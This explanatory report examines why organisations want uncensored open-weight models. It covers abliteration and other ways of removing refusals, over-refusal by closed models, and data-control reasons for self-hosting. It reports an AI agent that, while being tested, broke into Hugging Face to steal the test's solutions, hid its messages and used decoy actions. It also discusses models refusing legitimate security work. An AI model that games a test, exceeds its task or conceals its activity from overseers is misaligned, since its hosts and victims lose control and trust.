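# Why organisations want uncensored open-weight AI models, and how modified safeguards are governed

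## What is an uncensored open-weight model?

An uncensored open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and that someone has altered to refuse fewer requests. Most are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in response to a user's instructions. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Anyone with a copy of the model can remove these refusals by training it further or editing it.

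Criminals have an obvious use for uncensored open-weight models, but companies and public bodies want them too. These organisations have four motives, which public debate tends to conflate: they want to do work that ordinary models refuse, keep control of their data, avoid relying on a model from a country they distrust, or be independent of a supplier. These motives do not all require the same product. For example, a hospital that wants to keep patient records in its own building needs open weights, but may be satisfied with a model that refuses many requests.

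### Weights, open releases and closed services

A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the network turns the text it receives into the text it produces. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training adjusts billions of them. They hold everything the model has learned, including chemistry, grammar and its habit of refusing, so a developer cannot release the model's knowledge while preventing others from changing its refusals.

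In an open-weight release, the developer puts the model's weights on a public site, usually Hugging Face, the main host for such models. The release also includes the settings that software needs to run the model, a licence and, in most cases, a descriptive page called a model card. People can then run the model on hardware or cloud capacity that they control (self-hosting), alter it, and share the altered version. Small models run on an ordinary home computer, but most people would have to rent a machine powerful enough to run the largest ones.

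The press and the industry often use "open source" and "open weights" interchangeably, but open source means more. Open-source software comes with the code needed to inspect and rebuild it. The equivalent for a model would include its training data and training code, and many open-weight developers release neither. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the Chinese company DeepSeek a score of zero for explaining how it acquired its training data. DeepSeek says only that it used web pages, e-books, public information and data licensed from third parties. Sokhansanj (2025) adds in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that even releases without the code defining the model's architecture get called "open source". A buyer of an open-weight model can therefore test and change how it behaves, but has little means of checking what went into it.

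The developer of a closed model keeps the model file. Users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and it runs on servers operated by the developer or a licensed host. Closed models are still more capable than open ones. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, closed models held the top eight places on one widely used leaderboard in October 2026, and open models were a few months behind.

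### Where the safeguards sit, and which ones survive a download

A developer can limit harmful use at several points. Before training starts, it can filter the training data, for example by removing texts relevant to biological weapons, so that the model never learns the material. WXXI News describes early research in which such filtering reduced how often models gave harmful answers on that subject.

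After a model has learned general knowledge, workers show it which requests to refuse and how. This training is imprecise, so the model still answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. A filter is separate software that reads the user's request or the model's draft answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses filters to screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to *Media Monitor*. The provider can also monitor accounts and close them. In Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, the YouTuber PewDiePie says OpenAI banned him twice while he was building his own model, once explicitly for using output from OpenAI's models as training material.

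Data filtering and refusal training shape the weights themselves, so their effects are included when someone downloads a model. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's servers and are not part of the download. A developer may publish a filter separately, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but the person running the model decides whether to use it. The developer also cannot block that person by closing an account, since none is needed, or recall a file that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's bans, for example, cut PewDiePie off from its service but did not affect the model he was altering, a downloaded copy of Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba.

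Trained refusals remain in a model after it is downloaded, but users can edit the model to remove them. Filtering the training data is a more durable safeguard because removing refusals does not add the information that was filtered out, though someone can still try to add it through further training.

The safeguards a user encounters depend on how they access a model as well as on the model itself. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral publish weights and also run their own chat services. A person who uses DeepSeek's website is subject to any filters and account rules the company applies there, but a person who downloads the same model is not. A third option is to use an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access. These providers can choose whether to add a policy layer, meaning rules, filters and logs around the model.

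### Three things sold as "uncensored"

Open weights do not make a model uncensored. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), from the American developer Nous Research, describes a test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that commonly draw refusals, in which models that refuse less score higher. OpenAI's two open-weight models scored 5.6 and 4.8, below the company's closed GPT-5 at 11.3. Hermes 4, an open-weight model that Nous Research built to refuse less, scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode. These are a developer's own figures for 2025 models, but the differences are large enough to show that an open-weight model can be among the most likely to refuse.

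"Uncensored" is a market label, and sellers attach it to three different products.

An "uncensored" model sometimes means a refusal-removed model, which no longer declines harmful or sensitive requests. For example, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked a small Llama model from Meta for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The original model declined, but the altered version wrote the article, with a tabloid headline.

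Sometimes the seller means a model with fewer false refusals, which are refusals of requests that are legitimate in their context. A common example is a badly tuned model that refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program running on their own computer, because the request contains the word "kill". The aim here is better judgement about which requests are dangerous, and a developer can pursue it without removing the refusals that protect people. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers showed models sample replies to harmful requests before asking them new questions. Some samples stated a refusal and gave a reason, while others gave only the reason. Leaving out the statement of refusal raised the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 52 to 81 percent on one test set. Its compliance with harmful requests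 rose slightly, from 4 to 6 percent on one set and from 3 to 6 percent on another.

Sometimes "uncensored" refers to politics. The search company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to undo what Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes as Chinese Communist Party censorship. That aim does not require the model to help with fraud. Perplexity tested the result on more than a thousand examples covering sensitive subjects to see whether the model still evaded or sanitised its answers.

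A political restriction and a safety refusal look the same to a user who gets no answer, but *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes them by purpose. A safety refusal is meant to protect people from harmful content, while censorship is meant to control what they can find out. The researchers test for censorship by masking the political content of a prompt and seeing whether the model starts to answer. If it does, the political content, rather than any danger in the request, caused the refusal. The researchers acknowledge that earlier work had not found a reliable way to separate the two.

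A modifier can achieve one of these results without the others. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed nearly all of a large Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive topics, while the model still refused the harmful requests in a standard safety test. They adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights.

The reverse case is more awkward because much political restriction never takes the form of a refusal. When asked a sensitive question, the same Qwen model sometimes praised government policy in official-sounding language. García-Ferrero and colleagues had to use a second model as a judge because searching for stock apologies would have missed such answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a similar pattern across four Chinese models. They deflected in 23 percent of their answers to political requests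 in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels or heavily qualifying everything. Removing explicit refusals may therefore well leave a model that never says no but still steers Chinese-language users to the authorities. This is inferred from how the models answer and has not been measured, but it is a good reason to ask a vendor which restriction has actually been removed.

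### Fine-tuning, abliteration and merging

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected examples. Companies often do it for harmless reasons, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of insurance claims. If the examples show a model complying with requests it used to decline, it learns to comply. The political re-training behind R1 1776 is also fine-tuning, with different examples and a different aim.

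Abliteration (from "ablation" and "obliteration") edits a model's weights directly to suppress its trained tendency to refuse, without needing to teach it new answers. Most of the controversy about uncensored models in 2026 concerns this method, because hobbyists have automated it.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model. Someone can merge a model that no longer refuses requests with a more capable one, hoping the result will have both traits.

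All three permanently change the model file, unlike jailbreaking, which uses cleverly worded prompts to get an unaltered model to comply. A provider can patch its own service against a jailbreak but cannot patch a copy that someone else holds. People who alter a released model are downstream modifiers. Many of the files that circulate under their models' names come from redistributors, who compress an altered model or repackage it for home computers without changing its behaviour themselves.

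### Why refusal comes away from knowledge

Removing a model's refusals usually doesn't make it much less useful, because refusal training comes after the model has acquired its knowledge from an enormous body of text. This later training teaches the model a way of responding to certain requests and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

The best-known evidence for this picture comes from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal in each model depended on a single direction, roughly one line of variation in the model's internal activity. Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, with little effect on other abilities, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

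Later work has complicated this account without overturning its practical point. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the corrections. One group found that whole families of directions can control refusal, and another found that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms. A model may therefore still recognise a request as harmful after something has suppressed its refusal.

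Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared many kinds of refusal, including replies to requests that were incomplete or that asked for something the model had no means of doing. Suppressing the safety-related direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse and brought false refusals close to zero, but the other kinds persisted at rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent. An "uncensored" model, with its safety refusals removed, can therefore still decline requests for reasons unrelated to censorship. An organisation that only wants fewer false refusals can get them by abliteration, but this also removes warranted refusals, a loss that the gentler approach in *Refuse without Refusal* largely avoids.

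The claim that little else changes rests on tests of ability, but a model can keep its scores on those tests while its inclinations shift. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) put models through 21,600 decisions under uncertainty, a task unrelated to refusing harmful requests, and found that the edit changed how they made these decisions.

### From hobbyist releases to paid services

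Altered models began to appear in large numbers in 2023, and Sokhansanj found that most of the accounts behind them seemed to belong to individuals or small teams. Hosted access was rare. In October 2025, OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, listed one uncensored model among 529. By September 2026, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration was selling a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that "doesn't say no", in the company's words as quoted by Gizmodo. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes the company's pitch to security testers and an optional moderation layer that customers set themselves. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) describes a forum advertisement offering criminals a subscription for $35 to $75 a month. The security firm Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that this service runs on Qwen.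 Hobbyists, including PewDiePie, also remain active.

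## What work do organisations want done that ordinary models refuse?

Some jobs involve handling harmful material to prevent harm. Malware analysts read malicious code, and content moderators read threats. Their requests to a model can look exactly like those of the people they are working against, so a model trained to refuse those people will also refuse some analysts and moderators.

There is good evidence that ordinary models refuse computer security work that organisations want done, but much less evidence for other kinds of work. Even in the best-documented security case, the organisation solved its problem with an open-weight model that nobody had altered to refuse less.

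### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Researchers usually measure false refusals by giving a model harmless requests that sound alarming and counting how many it answers. They also give it harmful requests, because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* used this design, and even with its gentler method, Llama-3.1-8B failed to answer about a fifth of the harmless prompts on one test set.

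That figure does not measure how often an organisation's own staff would meet a refusal. The test set contains only prompts that sound dangerous, which most office work doesn't. An accounts department might go a year without a false refusal, while a malware analyst might get several a day. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, far behind the models companies could buy in 2026.

The Hermes 4 test covers newer models, including GPT-5, but it does not separate warranted refusals from unwarranted ones. A low score could mean that a model refuses harmless requests, or that it refuses to help with crimes.

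The public evidence on models released in 2026 is mostly complaints. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that many customers objected when Anthropic's Fable 5 model, released in June, refused harmless requests that touched on cybersecurity or biology. Complaints are reasonable evidence of where false refusals occur but poor evidence of how common such refusals are, because customers whose requests were answered had no reason to complain.

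### How Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been running the agent through ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Hugging Face believes the agent guessed that the company might hold the test's solutions and broke in to steal them, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

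The agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited Hugging Face's software for processing uploads. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of the technical report by the IT company noze, the activity lasted from 9 to 13 July and left a record of about 17,600 actions, 44 percent of them on a single day. The agent communicated through ordinary public services, including datasets on Hugging Face's own site, and scrambled its messages. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after unscrambling the messages.

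Hugging Face had to work out which credentials the agent had touched and which of its actions were decoys. There was too much material for people to read, so the security team used AI models to analyse it. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The team first tried closed models, but the analysis required sending them large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to noze's summary, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart as equivalent to launching one. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but later in July Fortune (2026) reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

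The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. They used it to decode the agent's hidden messages and build an interface for exploring the record of the attack. Self-hosting also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials within Hugging Face, which is a separate reason to want open weights.

Nobody appears to have removed GLM-5.2's refusals. Hugging Face's technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes it simply as an open-source model. According to noze, the team ran a copy that the chipmaker Nvidia had quantised, meaning that Nvidia stored the model's numbers at lower precision so that it would need less memory and be cheaper to run. This changed the file, but Nvidia did not train or edit the model to comply with more requests.

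An unaltered model may have been enough because of how the original requests were blocked. Hugging Face attributes the blocks to the providers' "guardrails", which could mean trained refusals or separate filters. If filters on the providers' servers blocked the requests, any self-hosted model would have avoided them, whatever its own training. If the closed models' trained refusals were responsible, GLM-5.2 must have been less likely to refuse this particular work. In either case, the incident is a good argument for having a capable open-weight model ready, but not for removing its refusals. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

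This account comes from Hugging Face, which was the victim and has a commercial interest in open models. But it named the closed models publicly, and Anthropic could easily dispute a false claim about them.

### Other defensive security work

Hugging Face mostly needed a model to read attack code, but defenders sometimes need one to write it. To check that a patch works, a security team may recreate the flaw in an isolated lab and attack it. Security firms also write exploits to test their clients' defences. These requests are harder for a model developer to allow than log analysis, because the resulting code would work just as well for a criminal.

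Refusals mainly delay defenders, who sometimes have very little time. In October 2026, researchers disclosed two major vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Businesses and governments took sites offline while they applied the fix, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026). A security team that loses a day to refusals in such a week leaves its systems exposed for a day longer.

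Other reports of models refusing security work give little detail. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, mentions that the author's own team recently had a version of Hugging Face's experience. One developer claimed that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, for a total of $250. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this is a user's claim, not a benchmark result.

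The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, cited Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face incident to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models readily handle. His argument has some force for work like Hugging Face's, where the refusal protected nobody. It is weaker for finding bugs, because a model that can find 15 critical flaws for a software's owner can also find them for an intruder. American restrictions still deny that help to anyone who lacks the skill or hardware to use an open model, though this benefit shrinks as open models improve and become easier to use.

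### Adversarial testing of AI agents

Companies are starting to let AI agents act for them, for example by handling customers' accounts at a bank. Before a bank does this, it needs to know whether a customer, or text hidden in a document, could trick the agent into doing something unauthorised. Testers try large numbers of such tricks, and a model can write and vary them faster than people can. An ordinary model may refuse to write them because it cannot tell that the target is a test system. The testers then try fewer attacks than a determined criminal would and miss some weaknesses.

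The startup Abliteration says agent testing is among the first areas where it has seen strong demand, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. WXXI News provides independent evidence that people do this sort of work, quoting the head of Alice, a security company that runs adversarial tests for AI developers. But such testers may not need a model with its refusals removed, because they can write some attacks by hand, and an unaltered open-weight model may write many of the others.

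Testing also requires containment, which making a model more compliant does not provide. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was undergoing a legitimate test of its hacking ability, run by a developer with far more resources than most companies. A smaller firm that uses a model without refusals to test its own systems would need to keep the model from reaching anyone else's.

### Moderation, investigation and grim subjects

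Online platforms train software on examples to detect abusive posts. Real examples of some kinds of abuse can be scarce or too private to share, so a moderation team may want a model to write artificial ones, such as threats or scam messages. If the model refuses, the team has fewer examples and its software misses more abuse.

Abliteration advertises to this market, promising a model that "doesn't say no". The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists moderation teams and the production of artificial training data among its uses. But a company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, both of which moderators have to deal with. A team that needs artificial examples of posts encouraging self-harm would therefore still be refused.

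Fraud and crime investigators mostly want help understanding existing text, such as a suspected scammer's messages. If a model refuses, someone has to go through the text by hand. A well-trained model should be able to help with this without writing anything harmful. Hugging Face's experience shows that closed models can fail even at this kind of task, but it concerned computer intrusion, so it doesn't show that they fail as often on bank fraud.

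Doctors may need to ask about lethal doses, lawyers may need to summarise evidence of sexual violence, and novelists write about murderers. Rewording the request probably resolves most such refusals within a few minutes, though a doctor treating an overdose may not have that long. The complaints about Fable 5 and biology are the closest thing to independent evidence here, and they concern false refusals. Someone can need a model that discusses overdoses sensibly without needing one that would also help plan a poisoning.

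### Abliteration.ai's altered GLM-5.3

Abliteration is the clearest example of a company selling other companies access to models with their refusals removed. In September 2026, when it was about a year old, it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released the month before. Customers use the model through a web browser or connect their own software to it, so they don't need the skill to alter a model or the hardware to run one.

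The company says it removed only the part of GLM-5.3 that produces refusals, so the model reasons and writes code as well as before. Fafuła found that abliteration changed how models from several families made unrelated decisions, which is a reason to doubt that nothing else changes. A buyer who plans to use the model as an agent should test its decisions as well as its coding.

Abliteration offers a free tier, pay-as-you-go pricing and enterprise contracts, and it launched a cheaper version in October. It says its target customers include security testers, moderation teams, machine learning researchers and defence contractors, but that does not show who actually pays. The search terms embedded in its website include phrases about prompts that OpenAI and Claude have refused, which would attract anyone who had just been refused, whatever they had asked for.

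Abliteration does not require standard identity verification. It argues that such checks are bad at separating legitimate use from abuse, which is partly right, since a passport does not show what someone plans to do with an exploit. But people behave differently when they can be traced, and identity records give investigators a place to start. For regular access, the company also stores only operational metadata, not prompts or responses. This protects a security team's sensitive work, but it may leave little evidence if a customer uses the service to commit a crime.

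In one of Abliteration's own demonstrations, the user asks for a script that lists the accounts on a company's network, says it is for an authorised test, and gives a reference number for the job. A model with default safeguards refuses, and Abliteration's model complies. The refusal would frustrate a real tester, but an intruder could type the same request with an invented number, and neither model could distinguish the intruder from the tester.

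Security firms disagree about whether defenders need such a product. Abliteration's co-founder, identified only as Devon in SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, argues that defenders must be able to reproduce attackers' behaviour and "move as fast as possible". Critics warn of misuse. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host quoted by Gizmodo, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies offering jailbroken versions of the same models.

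Much of this disagreement depends on whether the original GLM-5.3 refuses important defensive tasks that the altered version performs. If it does, the risk of misuse is easier to justify. Testers could find out by giving both versions the same tasks and counting the differences. Abliteration's demonstration compares its model with an unnamed provider's default, so a buyer cannot tell whether the original GLM-5.3 would also have refused. If the original would have done the task, the buyer didn't need the altered version for it.

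In 2025 Venice.ai, a chat service that advertises its privacy, worked with the developers of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Dolphin is a family of open-weight models fine-tuned to comply with more requests. Venice offers the new model to its own users, many of them private individuals, so the project shows what one company expected its users to like but is little evidence of what organisations need for their work.

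### What an organisation could use instead

Some closed laboratories run vetted-access programmes, relaxing certain safeguards for customers whose identity or purpose they have checked. OpenAI, for example, started one for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. The customer gets a more capable model than any open one, and the laboratory can watch for misuse and withdraw access. For planned work, such as a scheduled test of a client's defences, this is probably the best option if the customer can get approval and is allowed to send its data outside the organisation.

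An exemption from the provider is less reliable in an emergency. An organisation that applies after an attack has begun may have to wait while the attack continues, and even an approved customer depends on the provider's decisions about what the exemption covers. SANS, which trains security professionals, concluded from the Hugging Face case that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." It advises organisations to test an open-weight model with strong security skills before they need one. Similarly, noze recommends that an incident plan name the model to use when the usual one refuses.

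An unaltered open-weight model fits that role well, and Hugging Face has shown that it can work. Its main drawback is the hardware it needs. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a smaller company could manage with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and another replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four small Nvidia machines at a tolerable price, but neither offered a test. The model will also have been trained to refuse some requests, so the rehearsal should use realistic material. A model that summarises an attack log may still refuse to write an exploit.

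If a model declines a task, an organisation can try changing its instructions before changing the model. In *Refuse without Refusal*, better sample replies greatly reduced false refusals without altering any weights, although the experiment didn't test security work. Narrow fine-tuning changes the model by training it on examples of the particular task, such as explaining malicious code. This is meant to leave its other refusals in place, but the organisation has to check that they remain. It also needs suitable examples and staff who know how to use them, which many small security teams lack.

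That leaves a fairly small group of users with a good case for a model with its refusals removed, mainly authorised testers who need working attacks that the unaltered model has been shown to refuse. Abliteration removes the refusals that block their work, but it also removes those on every other harmful subject it affects. A bank that adopts such a model to test its defences will have a model that can also help a dishonest employee commit fraud.

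### How strong the evidence of demand is

WXXI News found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. According to researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, abliterated models now outnumber models with safeguards removed in other ways.

Such a count measures files, and the same altered model can appear many times in different formats. The count also depends on how easy the files are to make. A tool called Heretic has automated abliteration, which can now take a few minutes, and Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, says that work which once required a senior specialist now needs only a laptop costing about $400. When altered models are this easy to make, people will make more of them even if the number of serious users hasn't changed. A listing also doesn't show whether the person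 downloading the model works for a bank, writes fiction at home or runs scams.

Abliteration's claim of strong demand for agent testing is more specific, but it comes from the seller. The launch of a second, cheaper version suggests that the company expects more customers, but doesn't show how many it already has or how many of those are organisations.

Users' accounts suggest that they want something other than a model with its refusals removed. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack logs, the developer with 15 bugs wanted them fixed, and Fable 5's customers wanted answers to harmless questions. Hugging Face got what it needed from a model with its original training intact, and the developer apparently did too. Many companies also choose open weights for privacy, price or independence from a supplier, so adopting them does not in itself show that a company wants refusals removed.

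Security teams clearly want fewer false refusals, and they have a good case. Some organisations plausibly need a model with its refusals removed, especially for authorised attacks, but nobody has yet shown how many. A useful survey would ask buyers which tasks models had refused, whether the buyers had first tried an unaltered open-weight model or a vetted-access programme, and what those had failed to do.

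## Why does control over data lead organisations to open weights?

Hugging Face gained privacy by hosting a model itself, and many organisations want a self-hosted model for that reason alone. They hold documents that they can't or won't send to another company, and open weights let them run a capable model themselves.

Control over data is a good reason to self-host a model, but it is not a reason to remove the model's refusals. It also explains less of the recent growth in open-weight use than cost does.

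Suppose a German law firm wants a model to summarise a memo about whether a client's managers paid bribes. The lawyers owe the client confidentiality. Because the memo names people, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. It lets the firm have another company process the memo only under a contract that binds that company to the firm's instructions.

### Sending the memo to a closed model

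If a firm uses OpenAI's programming interface to summarise a memo, the memo goes to OpenAI's servers. Under its terms, OpenAI does not train on the memo unless the firm agrees. But by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include the memo and the summary. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent harm.

The firm can apply for zero data retention, which keeps its content out of these logs. OpenAI must approve the application and can later exclude particular models from the arrangement, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its software flags and have staff read it.

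Anthropic has stricter data retention rules for its most capable models. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that this overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those that its software flags. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. The software looks mainly for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it is unlikely to flag a memo about bribery, but the firm using the model can't promise its client that the memo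 won't be flagged.

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that even Microsoft, which sells access to Anthropic's models, restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms.

Buying a closed model through a cloud company does not necessarily avoid the developer's rules. To use Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer must instruct AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to retain its data and share it with the model's provider. Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS. The data could be both shared and kept in AWS if Anthropic examines it there, but a law firm should ask for a clear answer in writing. Microsoft tells customers that when a model requires retention, the model's provider controls how the data is stored, and the data may leave the customer's region.

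Anthropic has since offered eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for a limited time, according to its *Covered Models*, updated in November 2026. Anthropic can withdraw the offer, and 30-day retention remains the default, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change.

American authorities may also be able to obtain the memo. The CLOUD Act of 2018 (18 U.S.C. § 2713) requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is located. An AI company that processes customers' text on its servers probably counts as such a provider. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire et al., 2020) explains that what a provider must disclose depends on its control of the data, not the data's location.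 Choosing a data centre in Frankfurt therefore does not put the memo beyond an American court's reach.

Investigators still need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain the contents of communications, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains. The GDPR also restricts disclosure to foreign authorities, so an American order could require a disclosure that European law forbids. The US Justice Department acknowledges this type of conflict.

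Whether the provider keeps the memo matters more here than where it is stored, because a provider without a copy has nothing to hand over. If it has a copy, the order goes to the provider, and the law firm may not hear of it in time to argue that the memo is privileged.

### Using an open model on someone else's servers

If the firm sends the memo to an inference provider that runs an open-weight model, the model's developer never receives it, even if the developer is Chinese. But the memo still leaves the firm, and the inference provider replaces OpenAI as the outside company handling it. The provider could normally read the memo while processing it, its contract determines what it keeps, and if it is an American company, the CLOUD Act probably applies to it too.

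Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so a firm can look for a European host that keeps no logs, and switch to another if the terms get worse. A firm using Fable 5 cannot avoid Anthropic's retention policy by changing hosts, because the policy applies on every cloud that offers the model.

Technology can reduce how far the firm has to trust its provider. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a processor, designed to prevent the machine's operator from inspecting it, and remote attestation lets a customer check which software is running there. Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods offer stronger guarantees than a written policy, but also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and what to do after an incident. Closed developers can use these methods too, so the methods aren't an advantage specific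 to open weights.

### Running the model in the firm's own building

If the firm runs the model on its own hardware, no outside company needs to receive the memo. The weights do not send data to the developer, but the software that runs them might connect to the internet, so the firm should check the software or disconnect the machine.

The firm's own administrators may still be able to read the memo, and a court may still order the firm to disclose it. But the order goes to the firm, which knows what the memo is and can claim legal privilege.

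Self-hosting on rented cloud servers gives a firm less protection than self-hosting on its own hardware. The firm controls the model and the logs, but another company owns the servers. If only the firm holds the encryption keys, it is less clear whether that company "controls" the data under the CLOUD Act.

Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out that self-hosting also makes the firm responsible for security, updates and legal compliance. A small firm may handle these badly, and the memo might be easier to steal from a neglected server in a law office than from OpenAI.

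Some organisations therefore use different models for sensitive and less sensitive work. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built an internal chat tool on open-weight models and never puts customer data into outside closed models, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Financial Times report. The company chooses a model for each task based on the task's sensitivity and complexity.

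### Why closed developers want to see the traffic

Closed developers have a serious reason to keep customers' data, because some misuse can't be detected from any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Another may split a cyberattack into tasks that each look like ordinary research and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company can't catch such people by checking each request and immediately discarding it.

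Many of Anthropic's customers accepted this argument but still found the rule difficult to work under, especially those in regulated industries. Some handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see, so they wanted their own employees to do any human review.

Both companies have responded by trying to monitor traffic without their staff reading it. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and can use that to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account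 and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

These systems weaken the privacy case for self-hosting. A bank that objected only to Anthropic's staff reading its documents may no longer need an open model. But the developer's software still processes the documents, and the bank has to trust the developer's account of how the system works. Smaller users may not benefit. OpenAI's scheme does not cover a lawyer working alone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription, for example, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

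Self-hosting removes all monitoring by the developer. The law firm wants this privacy, but a criminal who downloads the same model also gets it. The developer cannot offer it only to the law firm, because it doesn't see what either user does with the model.

When a law firm moves to self-hosting, public safety probably suffers little, because its lawyers would not have used the model to write malware and serious criminals can download open models anyway. But the firm loses some protection. Anthropic says some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, and a firm that monitors only its own model cannot compare suspicious activity with attacks on other organisations, as a large provider can.

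### Keeping the same model

A customer of a closed service also depends on the provider to keep the model available. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that evening (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). During the suspension, customers could still use Anthropic's older models but not its best one.

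A government can ban the use of an open-weight model too, but downloaded copies would keep working.

Smaller changes can also disrupt an organisation's work. Forrester notes that Anthropic rerouted some Fable 5 queries to an older model. OpenAI offers dated versions of its models, which helps customers who need consistent behaviour, but it still controls the filters around them and decides when to retire a service, as it did with its Videos API in September 2026. An organisation that has spent months testing a self-hosted model can keep using exactly that model, though it also keeps the model's flaws until someone fixes them or replaces the model.

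In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026), who works for the data-software company Confluent, describes dependence on a single provider as the real risk to a business. But companies can reduce this dependence without open weights by using several closed suppliers. In a survey of technology chiefs at large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 81 percent said they were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the top favorites for enterprise users right now*. Open weights also let companies move the same model from one host to another.

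### Do organisations choose open weights for privacy or for cost?

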